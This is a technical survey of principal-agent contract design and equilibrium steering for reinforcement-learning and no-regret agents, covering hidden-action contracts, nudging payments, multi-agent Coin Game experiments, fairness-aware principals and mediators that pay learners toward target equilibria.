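In a principal-agent problem with hidden action, the agent chooses a costly action, and the principal sees only the outcome, which also depends on luck. Most models add limited liability, so the principal can pay the agent for success but can't fine it for failure. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) puts a problem of this kind in every state of a Markov decision process. In each state, the principal offers a contract, the agent sees it and acts, and the outcome determines the payment and the odds of the next state.

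### The cheapest payment for hidden effort

In one state of Ivanov and colleagues' example, the agent can work, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or do nothing, which is free and succeeds 10% of the time. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal.

If the principal pays $b$ for success, the agent expects $0.9b-0.8$ from working and $0.1b$ from idling. The two are equal at $b=1$, and by convention an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The principal then nets $0.9\times(14/9-1)=0.5$ on average, compared with about 0.16 if it pays nothing and the agent idles.

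The agent keeps $0.9-0.8=0.1$ only because its action is hidden and it also has limited liability. If the principal could see whether the agent worked, it would pay 0.8 for working and net 0.6. If it could instead impose fines, it could pay 0.9 for success and charge 0.1 for failure. Working and idling would then both be worth zero to the agent, and the principal would again net 0.6.

With more actions and outcomes, the principal solves a linear program for each action $a^*$ it might want. The program finds the payments $b(o)$, one for each outcome $o$, that get the agent to choose $a^*$ at the lowest average cost:

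$$\min_{b\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[b(o)\mid a^*]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}[b(o)\mid a^*]-c(a^*)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[b(o)\mid a]-c(a)\ \text{ for every } a,$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$ to the agent. The principal then compares the actions and picks the one that leaves it with the most.

The same program applies in each state of a Markov decision process once $-c(a)$ is replaced by the agent's reward from $a$ plus its continuation value. A contract offered later therefore changes the payment needed now.

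### Threats about later contracts

The full example has three states. The agent makes the choice above in a starting state, then makes it again in a left-hand state after a success or a right-hand state after a failure. The two later states are identical, and there is no discounting.

Ivanov and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the contract is the principal's best choice in every state. Working backwards, the principal pays 1 for success in either later state, so each of those states is worth 0.5 to the principal and 0.1 to the agent. Since both are worth the same to the agent, it has no reason of its own to prefer one, and the principal must pay 1 at the start too. Over the whole game, the principal nets 1 and the agent 0.2.

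A principal that can commit to all its contracts in advance can do better. If it announces that it will pay nothing in the right-hand state, the agent expects 0.1 on the left and nothing on the right, so it will work at the start for a payment of 0.9. The best such commitment, together with the agent's best reply, is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Ivanov and colleagues give the principal's payoff under this threat as 1.04, but they leave out the successes that occur by chance in the right-hand state while the agent is idle. Including these raises the payoff to about 1.056.

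The threat isn't credible because, once the game reaches the right-hand state, the principal would rather pay 1 and net 0.5 than carry out the threat and net 0.16. Even an agent that always works ends up there 10% of the time, and carrying out the threat then leaves both sides worse off. Overall, the threat raises the principal's payoff by 0.056 and lowers the agent's by 0.1. Ivanov and colleagues prefer the subgame-perfect solution for this reason, and because agents that are still learning will often reach the punished state by mistake.

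In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) instead study a principal that can commit to its contracts, which may depend on the whole history and may be randomized. In their example, the agent can first do a job that costs it 1/4 and is worth 1 to the principal. Either way, it then reaches the same state, where a second job costs it 1/2 and is worth 2. To get the second job done properly, the principal has to pay 3/4, because the agent could take a cheaper action that gives the same result half the time. The agent therefore keeps 1/4 after its cost.

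If its contracts don't depend on the past, the principal must also pay 1/4 for the first job, and it nets 2 in total. It can net 9/4 by offering the 3/4 only to an agent that did the first job, because the 1/4 the agent keeps at the end then covers the cost of that job.

Bollini and colleagues prove that finding the best contracts that depend only on the state and the period is NP-hard, even approximately, but that an algorithm can find nearly optimal contracts with memory in polynomial time. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, so the algorithm replaces the history with a single number, the utility the principal currently owes the agent. Guo and Hörner's rationing rule uses a similar number. In each state, the principal chooses a contract and a new promise for each possible next state, so that payments and new promises, net of costs, add up to the old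 promise. The algorithm works backwards from the last period over a finite grid of promises.

### Alternating between two decision problems

Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm starts with arbitrary contracts, such as ones that pay nothing, and repeats two steps. The first finds the agent's best reply in each state to any contract offered there, assuming that the current contracts apply in all later states. The second finds the principal's best contracts, holding those replies fixed. Each step is an ordinary decision problem for one player, so standard reinforcement learning can solve it without a model of the environment.

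Suppose success in the right-hand state is worth nothing to the principal, so it will never pay for work there. In the first round, the agent expects no later payments and needs 1 to work at the start. The principal offers 1 at the start and 1 in the left-hand state. In the second round, the agent knows reaching the left-hand state is worth 0.1 to the agent and will work at the start for 0.9, so the principal cuts the first payment to 0.9. Nothing changes after that. The first payment is the same as under the threat, but here the threat is credible.

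The general proof follows the same pattern. In the last period there is no future to consider, so the agent's reply to each contract is correct from the first round, and so are the principal's contracts. In the second round, the agent has correct expectations when it replies one period earlier, so the contracts for that period are also correct. If the periods run from 0 to $T$, every contract is correct after at most $T+1$ rounds. The argument requires the agent to see the current contract before it acts, so that its reply in a state doesn't depend on what the principal had planned to offer there.

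Ivanov and colleagues also state that each round is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error in the principal's values by a constant factor. This can't be true in general. Suppose success in the right-hand state is worth about 1.125 to the principal, the point at which paying for work there just breaks even. A tiny error in the principal's values then determines whether it pays. The agent's surplus in that state jumps between 0.1 and 0, and the payment it needs at the start jumps between 1 and 0.9. A contraction can't turn a tiny difference into a jump. The bound of $T+1$ rounds still holds, but a designer who stops early can rely only on the contracts for the last few periods.

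If there is no last period, the algorithm may never converge. In one example from the paper, the agent moves between two states with a discount factor of 0.9. The principal gains 1.5 whenever the state changes. Making the effort to change it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. In the first round, the principal offers 1.25 for leaving the first state. But an agent that expects this offer every time has a reason to stay there without making the effort, because the state sometimes changes by luck and the agent is paid anyway. It would then need about 1.65 to make the effort. The principal finds this too much and offers nothing, which returns the algorithm to its starting point.

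### Small errors and extra payments

A contract that leaves the agent exactly indifferent is fragile. Suppose the principal in the one-state example thinks that working costs the agent 0.79 when it actually costs 0.8. The principal offers 0.9875 for success, the agent stays idle, and the principal nets about 0.06 instead of 0.5. Offering nothing would net more, because the principal would not have to pay for lucky successes. If it overestimates the cost by the same amount, it loses only about 0.01.

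The remedy is to pay a little extra, which Ivanov and colleagues call nudging. If the principal's estimate of each action's value to the agent may be wrong by up to $E$, the difference between two actions may be wrong by up to $2E$. The principal therefore requires the recommended action to look better by at least $2E$. With $E=0.01$ in the one-state example, the payment rises by 0.025, which costs 0.0225 on average. Over a whole game, the principal is then guaranteed a payoff within

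$$2D_0+\frac{2}{d_{\min}}\sum_t\gamma^tE_t$$

of the optimum. Here $D_0$ is the accumulated error in the principal's own values, $E_t$ is the accumulated error in the agent's values at period $t$, and $d_{\min}$ measures how well outcomes reveal actions. In the example $d_{\min}$ is 0.8, the difference between the two success rates. If working hardly changes the odds of success, even small errors become expensive to insure against. The bound also assumes that each action makes some outcome likelier than every other action does, which needn't hold with three or more actions.

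Bollini and colleagues face the same problem because their algorithm works on a grid, so the agent may gain up to some small $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. They replace each payment $p$ with

$$p'=(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)\,p+\sqrt\varepsilon\,r,$$

where $r$ is the principal's reward. This amounts to giving the agent a share $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the principal's net profit on top of its old payoff. A deviation that costs the principal more than $\sqrt\varepsilon$ now costs the agent more than $\varepsilon$, which outweighs anything it could gain. The agent may still deviate, but only in ways that do the principal little harm. If the principal's reward is at most 1 per period, the total loss over $H$ periods is at most $(H+1)\sqrt\varepsilon$.

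In practice, errors may do less damage than in these worst cases. Ivanov and colleagues trained a principal on three randomly generated decision trees with 1,023 states each, and tested its contracts on an agent that always gave an exact best reply. Without nudging, the principal came within about 2% of the optimal payoff, although it recommended the right action in only about 90% of states. The mistakes were probably in states that play rarely reached or where the choice made little difference.

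*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal that knows the true transition probabilities and an agent that believes in different ones. The contract must be attractive under the agent's beliefs, but the principal's expected payment depends on the true probabilities. If the agent in the one-state example thought that work succeeded only 80% of the time, it would need a payment of about 1.14, and the principal's net payoff would fall to about 0.37.

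In 20 random problems with five states and three periods, however, the principal did better on average with a mistaken agent, promising more but paying out less. This can happen because the linear program minimises the true expected payment, so it tends to place payments on outcomes that the agent wrongly thinks are likely. The agent then earns less than it expected when it accepted the contract, so its consent is weak evidence that it gains from the deal.

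### When the principal can see the actions

Most of these difficulties disappear if the outcome reveals the action. The principal then pays the agent exactly what it gives up by following the recommendation, and nothing if it does anything else. The agent ends up with the same value in every state as it would have had without a principal. Later contracts therefore don't affect the payment it needs now, and if Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm starts from zero payments, it finishes in one round even when the game has no end. Commitment no longer helps the principal either, because the agent already gets only what it would earn without a principal, and no threat can push it lower when payments can't be negative.

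Rokhlin and Ougolnitsky, in *Optimal Incentive Strategy in a Discounted Stochastic Stackelberg Game*, extend this simplification to a manager who pays $m$ producers. Each producer's cost $g_i(x,a)$ depends on the state $x$ and on everybody's actions $a$, and a producer that does nothing has no costs. The manager first solves a Markov decision process as if she made all the decisions and bore all the costs herself. This gives a planned action $u_i(x)$ for each producer in each state. She then pays

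$$c_i(x,a)=g_i(x,a)+\frac{\varepsilon}{m}(1-\gamma)\max\big(0,\,1-|a_i-u_i(x)|\big).$$

The first term reimburses the producer's cost, so its net payoff is the second term, a small premium that is largest when it follows the plan. The premium is the same in every state, so a producer has no reason to steer the game towards particular states. Following the plan is the only Nash equilibrium, and the premiums have a total present value of $\varepsilon$. With two producers, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, each producer gets a premium of 0.05 per period. No other scheme can improve the manager's payoff by more than $\varepsilon$ over this one, because a producer can always do nothing and so never accepts a payoff below zero.

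The formula also reimburses a producer that ignores the plan, however much it spends. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a related tradition in which the principal covers costs only when the agent fulfils the plan. As in the manager's problem, the only difficulty left is choosing the plan, which dynamic programming can handle. The survey also describes how, if the principal is short-sighted, an agent that looks further ahead may depart from an early plan to change later ones. In one example this benefits both of them. Payments that depend on the history remove the incentive to depart from the plan.

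All these schemes require the principal to know the agents' costs. Otherwise, a producer could exaggerate its costs and be reimbursed for the exaggeration. The dynamic pivot mechanism addresses this private-information problem.

### Several agents and the Coin Game

Ivanov and colleagues also let a principal observe several agents' joint action and pay them according to it. The principal wants the highest social welfare for the smallest payments. It tries to make the recommended policy dominant, as in k-implementation.

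In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Paying each player 1 when both cooperate makes cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. If the principal also promises 2 to a player who cooperates alone, cooperating is as good as defecting whatever the other player does. The scheme then relies on indifferent players choosing to cooperate, but slightly larger payments would make cooperating strictly better.

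In a Markov game, the payment that makes a policy dominant depends on everything the other agents might do from then on, which is far too much to compute. The principal therefore trains on a simplified game in which each other agent either always follows the recommendations or always acts as if there were no principal.

The main test was the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a 7 by 7 grid for 50 steps per episode. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, so each coin that goes to the wrong agent lowers the total reward by 0.8. Selfish agents collect both colours. After training the principal, the researchers tested its contracts on new agents that learned from scratch to maximise only their own rewards and payments.

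Total welfare came close to what fully cooperative agents achieve, and the principal paid out just over 30% of that welfare. The new agents followed the recommendations in 80 to 90% of states. On average, each agent earned about the same with its learned policy as with the recommended one, whether the other agent followed the recommendations or its own policy.

A simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid out a fixed share of welfare in every state, did clearly worse. It paid too much in states where the agents would have behaved well anyway and too little in states where they were tempted not to. The trained principal could concentrate its payments where the agents were tempted. The fixed share resembles reward-sharing contracts between players, except that the money comes from outside the game.

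Results were less favourable in a smaller version of the game, on a 3 by 3 grid with 20 steps. The new agents fell short of the best welfare and did no better than under a fixed share. They found policies that earned 5 to 10% more than the recommended ones, so the recommendations were not dominant. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the simplification used in training caused this. Raising the payments by 10% of welfare solved the problem, but the fixed share still fell short after the same increase.

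The failure in an easier game suggests that the success on the larger grid was partly due to luck, or to agents failing to find profitable deviations. The tests can show that particular learners didn't find a better policy, but not that none existed. A designer using this method would need to test the contracts on new agents and keep money in reserve for larger payments.

### One contract for agents of different ability

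A principal that maximises welfare may still leave some agents with very little, especially if agents differ in ability and it can't observe those differences. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies a principal that must offer all agents the same contract. In each state, the principal chooses the share of output that every agent keeps, and takes the rest. Each agent has a hidden ability that scales its output, incurs a fixed cost for acting, and can reject the contract.

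They compare two ways of making the principal less greedy. One adds the agents' output to its objective with a weight $\lambda$. The other subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance in accumulated wealth across all parties, including the principal. The principal must still value its own profit, because one that cared only about equality could make everybody equally poor by offering contracts that nobody accepts.

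The tests used a version of the Coin Game with two agents of different ability. The table shows averages over five training runs. Equality is one minus the Gini index, so 1 means all three parties end up with the same wealth.

| | Total welfare | Equality | Wealth of the poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy principal** | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| **Fixed share of 2/3** | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
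| **Output bonus, $\lambda=12$** | 43.0 | 0.852 | 6.9 |
| **Variance penalty, $\lambda=1$** | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The greedy principal and the agents all did very badly, because the principal learned to offer contracts that barely covered the agents' costs. This left the agents little reason to take part or improve. The variance penalty gave the most equal result without reducing total welfare. But paying the agents a fixed share of two thirds, which would split wealth equally among the three parties if the agents were identical, produced the same total and was fairly equal. Learning mainly helped the poorest party, which got about 30% more than under the fixed share.

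The second test used Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy where agents collect resources, trade them and build houses. The principal couldn't see what anyone owned. With $\lambda=0.1$, the variance penalty raised total welfare to 306, compared with 181 for the fixed share, and roughly doubled the poorest party's wealth. Equality was about the same under both.

With $\lambda=1$, total welfare under the variance penalty fell to 152, below the 171 that the agents produced without a principal. The weakest penalty tested gave the best results, but these varied widely between training runs. Five runs are too few to tell whether accounting for fairness caused the improvement.

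## Paying learning players until they settle on a target equilibrium

Most of the designs described so far make the target an equilibrium and leave the players to find it. Ivanov and colleagues trained new learners under their contracts, but that only showed where those particular learners ended up. Two lines of work build the learning into the theory, with a mediator who pays the players while they learn. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each player's average regret goes to zero. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that studied caring players) assumes that the players' next policies depend only on their current policies and the rewards they face.

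The Stag Hunt, which Wang and colleagues used to test gifting, shows why this is needed. In Huang and colleagues' version, with payoffs divided by 5 to lie between 0 and 1, two hunters get 1 each and a lone hunter gets 0. A player who gathers gets 0.8 if the other hunts and 0.4 if the other also gathers. Both players hunting and both gathering are again equilibria, but hunting has the higher expected payoff only if the other player hunts more than two thirds of the time. If both learners start out hunting less often than that, they typically end up gathering.

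### Why a fixed budget runs out

In Zhang and colleagues' steering problem, the players repeat the same game for $T$ rounds. A mediator knows the game and a bound $R(T)$ on each player's regret. This bound must grow more slowly than $T$, and many standard algorithms achieve one close to $\sqrt T$. The mediator can offer non-negative payments that depend on what the players do. Regret includes these payments, so a player who keeps ignoring a good offer builds up regret.

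As $T$ grows, the mediator wants the average payment per round to go to zero and the outcomes to become indistinguishable from those of the target equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues measure how far the outcomes are from the target by the directness gap, which adds up the absolute differences between how often each outcome occurs and how often it would occur under the target. If the target is a single outcome, half the gap is the share of rounds that end in some other outcome.

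In some games, a mediator with a fixed total budget, however large, cannot steer the players to the target equilibrium, although one with unlimited money could pay for the behaviour it wants. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a coordination game, and the same argument works in the Stag Hunt. Suppose the players gather whenever mutual gathering is an equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. To break this equilibrium, the mediator must promise more than 0.4 to a player who hunts alone. Whenever it does, the players let one of them hunt alone and collect the money. A budget of 100 pays for fewer than 250 such rounds, and the players gather in all the others.

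These players still satisfy the no-regret assumption. They build up regret only in the rounds when they collect payments, so their total regret stays below a fixed number, while a bound like $\sqrt T$ keeps growing. Early on, when the bound is still small, they can play any equilibrium of the game with payments and have no regret. The total payment must therefore be allowed to grow with the number of rounds $T$, and the mediator can at most require that it grow more slowly than $T$.

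### A small bonus and a large compensation

For one-shot games, Zhang and colleagues start from k-implementation's zero-cost promises and add a small bonus. A player who chooses its target action is paid $\alpha$ if everyone else does too, and $1+\alpha$ if someone deviates. A player who deviates gets no payment.

The target action is then better than any alternative by at least $\alpha$, whatever the other players do. If the others comply, the target action is already a best reply because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus adds $\alpha$. If another player deviates, sticking to the target loses at most 1 because all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the compensation covers that loss.

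Every round in which a player strays therefore adds at least $\alpha$ to its regret, so a player with little regret can't stray often. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer lapses but a higher payment in every round that goes well. With $n$ players, Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T},$$

and prove that the average payment to each player and the directness gap are then both at most $2\sqrt\varepsilon$.

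For two players with $R(T)=\sqrt T$, $\varepsilon$ is $8/\sqrt T$. With a million rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.008, so the payments and the gap are each at most about 0.18, and the players miss the target in at most 9% of rounds. With a hundred million rounds, the bound on the payments and the gap falls to about 0.06, but the total paid to a player can rise from about 179,000 to 5.7 million. This bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

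These figures cover the worst case, in which some other action is just as good as the target one. In the Stag Hunt, a player who gathers while the other hunts already loses 0.2, so the compensation alone makes hunting better by at least 0.2 and the mediator can drop the bonus. With total payoffs of at most 2 and a regret bound of $\sqrt T$, a player's regret over a million rounds is at most 2,000, so the player can stray in at most 10,000 rounds, or 1%. The average payment to each player is then at most 0.01 instead of 0.18, which gives a designer who can choose among equilibria good reason to pick a strict one.

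### Sequential games and unseen intentions

Zhang and colleagues then study extensive-form games, in which play follows a tree of moves and players may not see every move. A mediator can write a Markov game with a fixed number of periods as such a tree, but the tree needs a separate branch for every history. Two players with two actions each produce about a million endpoints in ten periods, even without random events.

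Steering is harder here for two reasons. First, a strategy says what to do in many situations, but play reaches only some of them, so the mediator may never find out whether a player would have complied in the others. Second, learning algorithms for these games rely on each player's payoff being linear in its strategy when the strategy is written as probabilities of sequences of moves, and a bonus for complying everywhere would make the payoff nonlinear.

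If the mediator can see whole strategies, as it might with software whose policies it can inspect, steering still works with a fixed cap on payments. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s strategy, $d_i$ its target strategy and $u_i$ its reward. The payment is

$$\alpha\,d_i^{\top}x_i+\big[u_i(x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(x_i,x_{-i})\big]-\min_{x_i'}\big[u_i(x_i',d_{-i})-u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\big].$$

The first term is a bonus that is largest when the player follows the target. The second replaces what the player earned with what it would have earned if everyone else had followed the target. The third keeps the payment from going negative, and it doesn't affect incentives because it doesn't depend on the player's own choice. So each player learns as if the others were already following the target, in which case following it is a best reply. The payments and the gap again shrink at the rate $T^{-1/4}$, but the bound is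 now also proportional to the number of endpoints.

When the mediator sees only actual play, no fixed cap on payments works in every game. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a Stag Hunt for $n$ players. Chance picks one of $n+1$ equally likely cases. In $n$ of them, a single player acts alone and gets ½ for choosing hare or 0 for choosing stag. In the remaining case, the players move in turn, starting with one picked at random. If a player chooses hare, the game ends and everyone gets 0. If all choose stag, each gets 1. A player can't tell which case it is in when it moves.

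Suppose everybody chooses hare, and the mediator wants to persuade one player to switch to stag. If it pays her for choosing stag when she acts alone, it will have to keep paying after everybody has switched to stag, because that situation comes up just as often then and looks the same. The other option is to pay her when she moves first in the group hunt, chooses stag and sees the next player choose hare. This happens only $1/n$ as often as acting alone, so the payment has to exceed $n/2$ to make up for the ½ she gives up. With 40 players it would have to exceed 20, in a game where nobody can earn more than 1.

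In the one-shot game, the mediator could see when a player had deviated and paid compensation only then. Here it usually can't tell. For any fixed cap on payments, there is some game with enough players that the mediator can't steer them to the target equilibrium, even if they have zero regret.

### Letting the compensation grow

Zhang and colleagues get around this by letting the cap rise with the length of play. If every player complied along the path actually taken, each gets $\alpha$. If any player deviated, those who didn't each get a large payment $P$.

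This doesn't make the target dominant, so the proof relies on the players' low regret instead. If two players often deviated in the same round, either could have collected $P$ by complying and would have large regret, so joint deviations must be rare. When a player deviates, the others are therefore nearly always complying, and it faces almost the same incentives as at the target equilibrium. Deviating doesn't raise a player's payoff there, and the bonus makes it strictly worse.

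With regret of order $\sqrt T$, the average payment falls at the rate $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. The cap $P$ grows like $T^{1/8}$. The paper's summary also gives $T^{-1/8}$ for the directness gap, but its theorem has the faster rate $T^{-1/4}$.

The theorem is of little practical use for budgeting payments. It applies only when $\alpha$ is at most 1, which requires $T\ge 65{,}536\,|Z|^4$ for a tree with $|Z|$ endpoints. A game with ten endpoints needs about 655 million rounds, and the theorem then guarantees only that the average payment is at most 2, twice the largest possible reward.

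The experiments were much more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested three-player Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker; Sheriff, in which a smuggler can bribe an inspector; Battleship on grids of four squares; and a game between two drivers competing for passengers. The learners used CFR+, a method developed for solving poker. The mediator paid nothing in the first ten rounds, and the researchers held $P$ constant and adjusted $\alpha$ according to how far play was from the target. Steering brought the learners to the best value of the mediator's objective in all four games. A cap of 8 or less was usually enough for them to reach the exact equilibrium after finitely many rounds. Larger caps worked faster but cost more.

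This doesn't conflict with the impossibility result, because the players in that result behave as badly as their regret allows, whereas CFR+ isn't designed to exploit the mediator. The tests show that ordinary learners can be far easier to steer than those worst-case players, but not how much a less cooperative learner could extract from the mediator.

### Random targets need advice

Payments alone can't keep players at a target equilibrium that requires them to choose at random. Zhang and colleagues use a game in which two players each get 1 if their choices match and −1 if they differ. A third player, who has no choice to make, loses 10 whenever the first two match. In the equilibrium with the highest welfare, the first two players choose at random, so they match only half the time.

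Suppose they instead play a pure equilibrium of the game with payments whenever one exists. If the first two players match in that equilibrium, the third player loses 10. For a mismatch to be an equilibrium, the mediator must pay each of the first two players at least 2, because each could gain that much by switching to match the other. The mediator could also arrange its payments so that no pure equilibrium exists, but then it must offer more than 2 for outcomes that occur regularly. Either the match or the payment therefore persists, even though the players have no regret.

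The mediator can solve this problem by tossing a coin for each player and privately telling each what to choose. "Follow the advice" is a single, non-random strategy, so the mediator can reward it like any other. A player told to choose A learns nothing about the other's coin and is indifferent between its options, so a tiny bonus is enough to make it obey. Zhang and colleagues show that with advice their schemes can reach any Bayes-correlated equilibrium. These are the outcomes that a fully informed mediator can produce through private recommendations that players are willing to follow, and they include all mixed Nash equilibria.

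If the mediator sees whole strategies, it also doesn't need to know the best equilibrium at the start. It can search for that equilibrium while it steers, at the slower rate of $T^{-1/6}$. Zhang and colleagues left open whether this is possible in sequential games when the mediator sees only actual play.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, show that it is, even if the mediator starts without knowing the players' rewards. The shortfall from the mediator's best equilibrium and the directness gap both shrink at about $T^{-1/4}$, and average payments at about $T^{-1/8}$. Their result needs a stronger assumption about the players. The mediator labels some rounds as tests and others as steering, and each player must have vanishing regret within every label. In their Stag Hunt tests, the players began to follow the mediator's advice almost at once,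 and the remaining delay arose because the mediator's early advice was close to random. They list Markov games among the open problems.

### Large populations with states

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies games with states, but for very large populations. In these mean-field games, each agent moves between states on its own, but its reward may depend on how the whole population is distributed. The mediator knows neither the transition probabilities nor the agents' rewards.

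The mediator can still steer the population towards a given policy. In each state that agents reach, it compares the share of agents choosing each action with the share under the target policy, and rewards the actions that too few agents choose. This comparison doesn't require knowing which states the actions lead to. The mediator learns the transitions from what it observes and changes the target as its estimates improve.

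Because the target changes, the ordinary no-regret condition is too weak, since a learner could satisfy it over the whole period and still respond badly for long stretches. Widmer and colleagues require low regret over every interval of rounds, which simple methods such as online gradient descent achieve. The average shortfall from the mediator's best outcome then shrinks at a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds.

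Average payments go to zero only if the agents have no rewards of their own. Otherwise, the mediator tops up every action to the same maximum reward so that the agents' own preferences cancel out. If the maximum is 1 per step and an agent earns 0.6 at the target, the mediator pays that agent 0.4 per step forever. Widmer and colleagues treat this standing cost as their baseline and say that cheaper schemes may exist. Some standing cost is unavoidable when the target isn't an equilibrium of the original game, but under this scheme the mediator pays it even when the target is already an equilibrium.

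### Learners whose next policy depends on the current one

Huang and colleagues object that having no regret usually takes careful processing of the whole history, whereas people have limited attention and give too much weight to recent events. They study Markovian agents, whose policies change according to

$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\,\cdot\mid\pi_t,\;r+u_t).$$

Here $\pi_t$ stands for all the agents' policies at step $t$, $r$ for their own rewards in a Markov game, $u_t$ for the non-negative rewards the mediator adds, and $f$ for the agents' learning rule. The mediator doesn't know $f$, but it has a finite list $\mathcal F$ of candidates that includes $f$, and it can simulate each of them. It gets only one run of $T$ steps with the real agents.

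The mediator looks for the strategy $\psi$ for choosing the additions that does best on average over the candidates. Its result under rule $f$ is

$$\beta\,G_f(\psi)-C_f(\psi),$$

where $G_f(\psi)$ is the expected score of the policies the agents end up with, $C_f(\psi)$ is the total expected payment, and $\beta$ sets how much the goal matters relative to the cost. The strategy may depend on the whole history, because the way agents responded to earlier payments is the mediator's only evidence about their learning rule. It computes the strategy in simulation beforehand and doesn't revise it during the run. The strategy already specifies how to react to each response.

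An optimal strategy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other strategy lowers the cost or the shortfall under one candidate rule without raising either of them under some rule. If $\beta$ is large enough, an optimal strategy also brings the agents close to the goal under every candidate rule, provided that some strategy can. The formula for the required $\beta$ is very conservative. It gives 100,000 for one known rule, two agents in a one-shot game, 500 steps, additions of at most 1 and an allowance of 0.01. Values of 20 and 70 were enough in Huang and colleagues' own Stag Hunt tests.

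### When the agents can be steered

Huang and colleagues prove that a mediator can steer agents that follow the natural policy gradient, also known as replicator dynamics, if it knows their learning rule. Such an agent multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\alpha A}$, where $A$ is how much better the action is than the agent's current average and $\alpha$ is now the learning rate. Every action must start with a positive probability, since multiplying zero leaves it at zero. The mediator also needs enough time and a high enough limit on the additions. The proof chooses additions that make $A$ proportional to $\log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target policy, so that each step moves the agents directly towards it.

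Suppose both agents in the Stag Hunt, with its original payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, hunt 10% of the time, the learning rate is 0.01, and the mediator wants them to hunt 99% of the time after 500 steps. The logarithm of the odds of hunting must rise from −2.2 to 4.6. Each step raises it by 0.01 times the advantage of hunting over gathering, so a steady rise requires an advantage of about 1.36 throughout. At first, hunting is worse by 1.7, so the mediator must add about 3.1 to its payoff. By the end, hunting is better by 0.97 without any payment, so the mediator only needs to add about 0.4.

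A mediator with more time could stop paying once both agents hunt more than two thirds of the time, because hunting would then have the higher payoff and the learning rule would keep moving them towards it. A fixed total budget is therefore enough for these agents, although no fixed budget is enough for every no-regret learner. The players in the impossibility proof go back to gathering as soon as the money runs out.

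If the mediator doesn't know the agents' learning rule, it must be able to identify the rule quickly. Suppose that, whatever the agents' policies, some choice of additions to their rewards makes any two rules in the candidate set $\mathcal F$ respond differently by at least $\zeta$. The number of steps needed to identify the rule with error probability $\delta$ is then of order $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/\zeta$, so even a large candidate set is manageable. The agents keep learning while the mediator identifies the rule, so steering must also be possible from whatever policies they have reached by then.

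### Tests with an uncertain learning rule

When there are only a few candidate rules, the mediator can track the probability of each and choose its additions based on those probabilities and the agents' policies. Huang and colleagues tested this method on the Stag Hunt with 500 steps and two possible rules. The learning rate varied randomly around 0.7 under one rule and around 1.0 under the other. They compared the method with strategies trained for only one of the two rules. A run succeeded if the agents ended within 0.01 of the best total payoff.

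| Strategy | Slow learners (0.7): success | Slow: cost | Fast learners (1.0): success | Fast: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained for slow learners** | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| **Trained for fast learners** | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| **Tracks the probabilities** | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Tracking the probabilities saves about a quarter of the cost when the learners are fast. But it fails in 13% of runs with slow learners, while the strategy that always assumes slow learners rarely fails. A mediator that mainly wants to reach the target would do better to assume the learners are slow and overpay a little. That assumption works for both kinds of learner because their learning rules differ only in speed, and stronger payments help with both.

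In another test, stronger payments could backfire. Ten agents had no rewards of their own, and the mediator gained only if all ten chose the same particular action. Some agents were "avaricious" and tended to learn more slowly when their payments exceeded a threshold, which prolonged the payments. Each agent had one of two thresholds or none, so there were $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible combinations. An avaricious agent behaves like any other below its threshold, so the mediator has to pay more than that to identify it.

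Tracking every probability is impractical with a list this long, so the mediator spent the first 30 steps identifying the agents and then steered as if its best guess were correct. With payments designed to tell the types apart, it identified the agents almost perfectly in those 30 steps. With random payments, this took more than 300 steps. The mediator's final results were close to those of one that knew the rule from the start.

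Huang and colleagues also tried a version of the Stag Hunt on a grid, where the agents were neural networks and the mediator saw only their recent behaviour. The agents learned to go after hares when they weren't paid, but learned to hunt the stag together when they were. This suggests that the mediator doesn't always need to see the agents' policies.

### Choosing between the two assumptions

The two assumptions overlap. In a one-shot game, the natural policy gradient is the same as multiplicative weights, which is a no-regret method if the learning rate is small enough for the length of play. Zhang and colleagues use multiplicative weights to illustrate a Stag Hunt. The method doesn't need to store the history, because the current probabilities summarise it. So learners need less memory to achieve no regret than Huang and colleagues imply, although some people and programs still won't achieve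 it.

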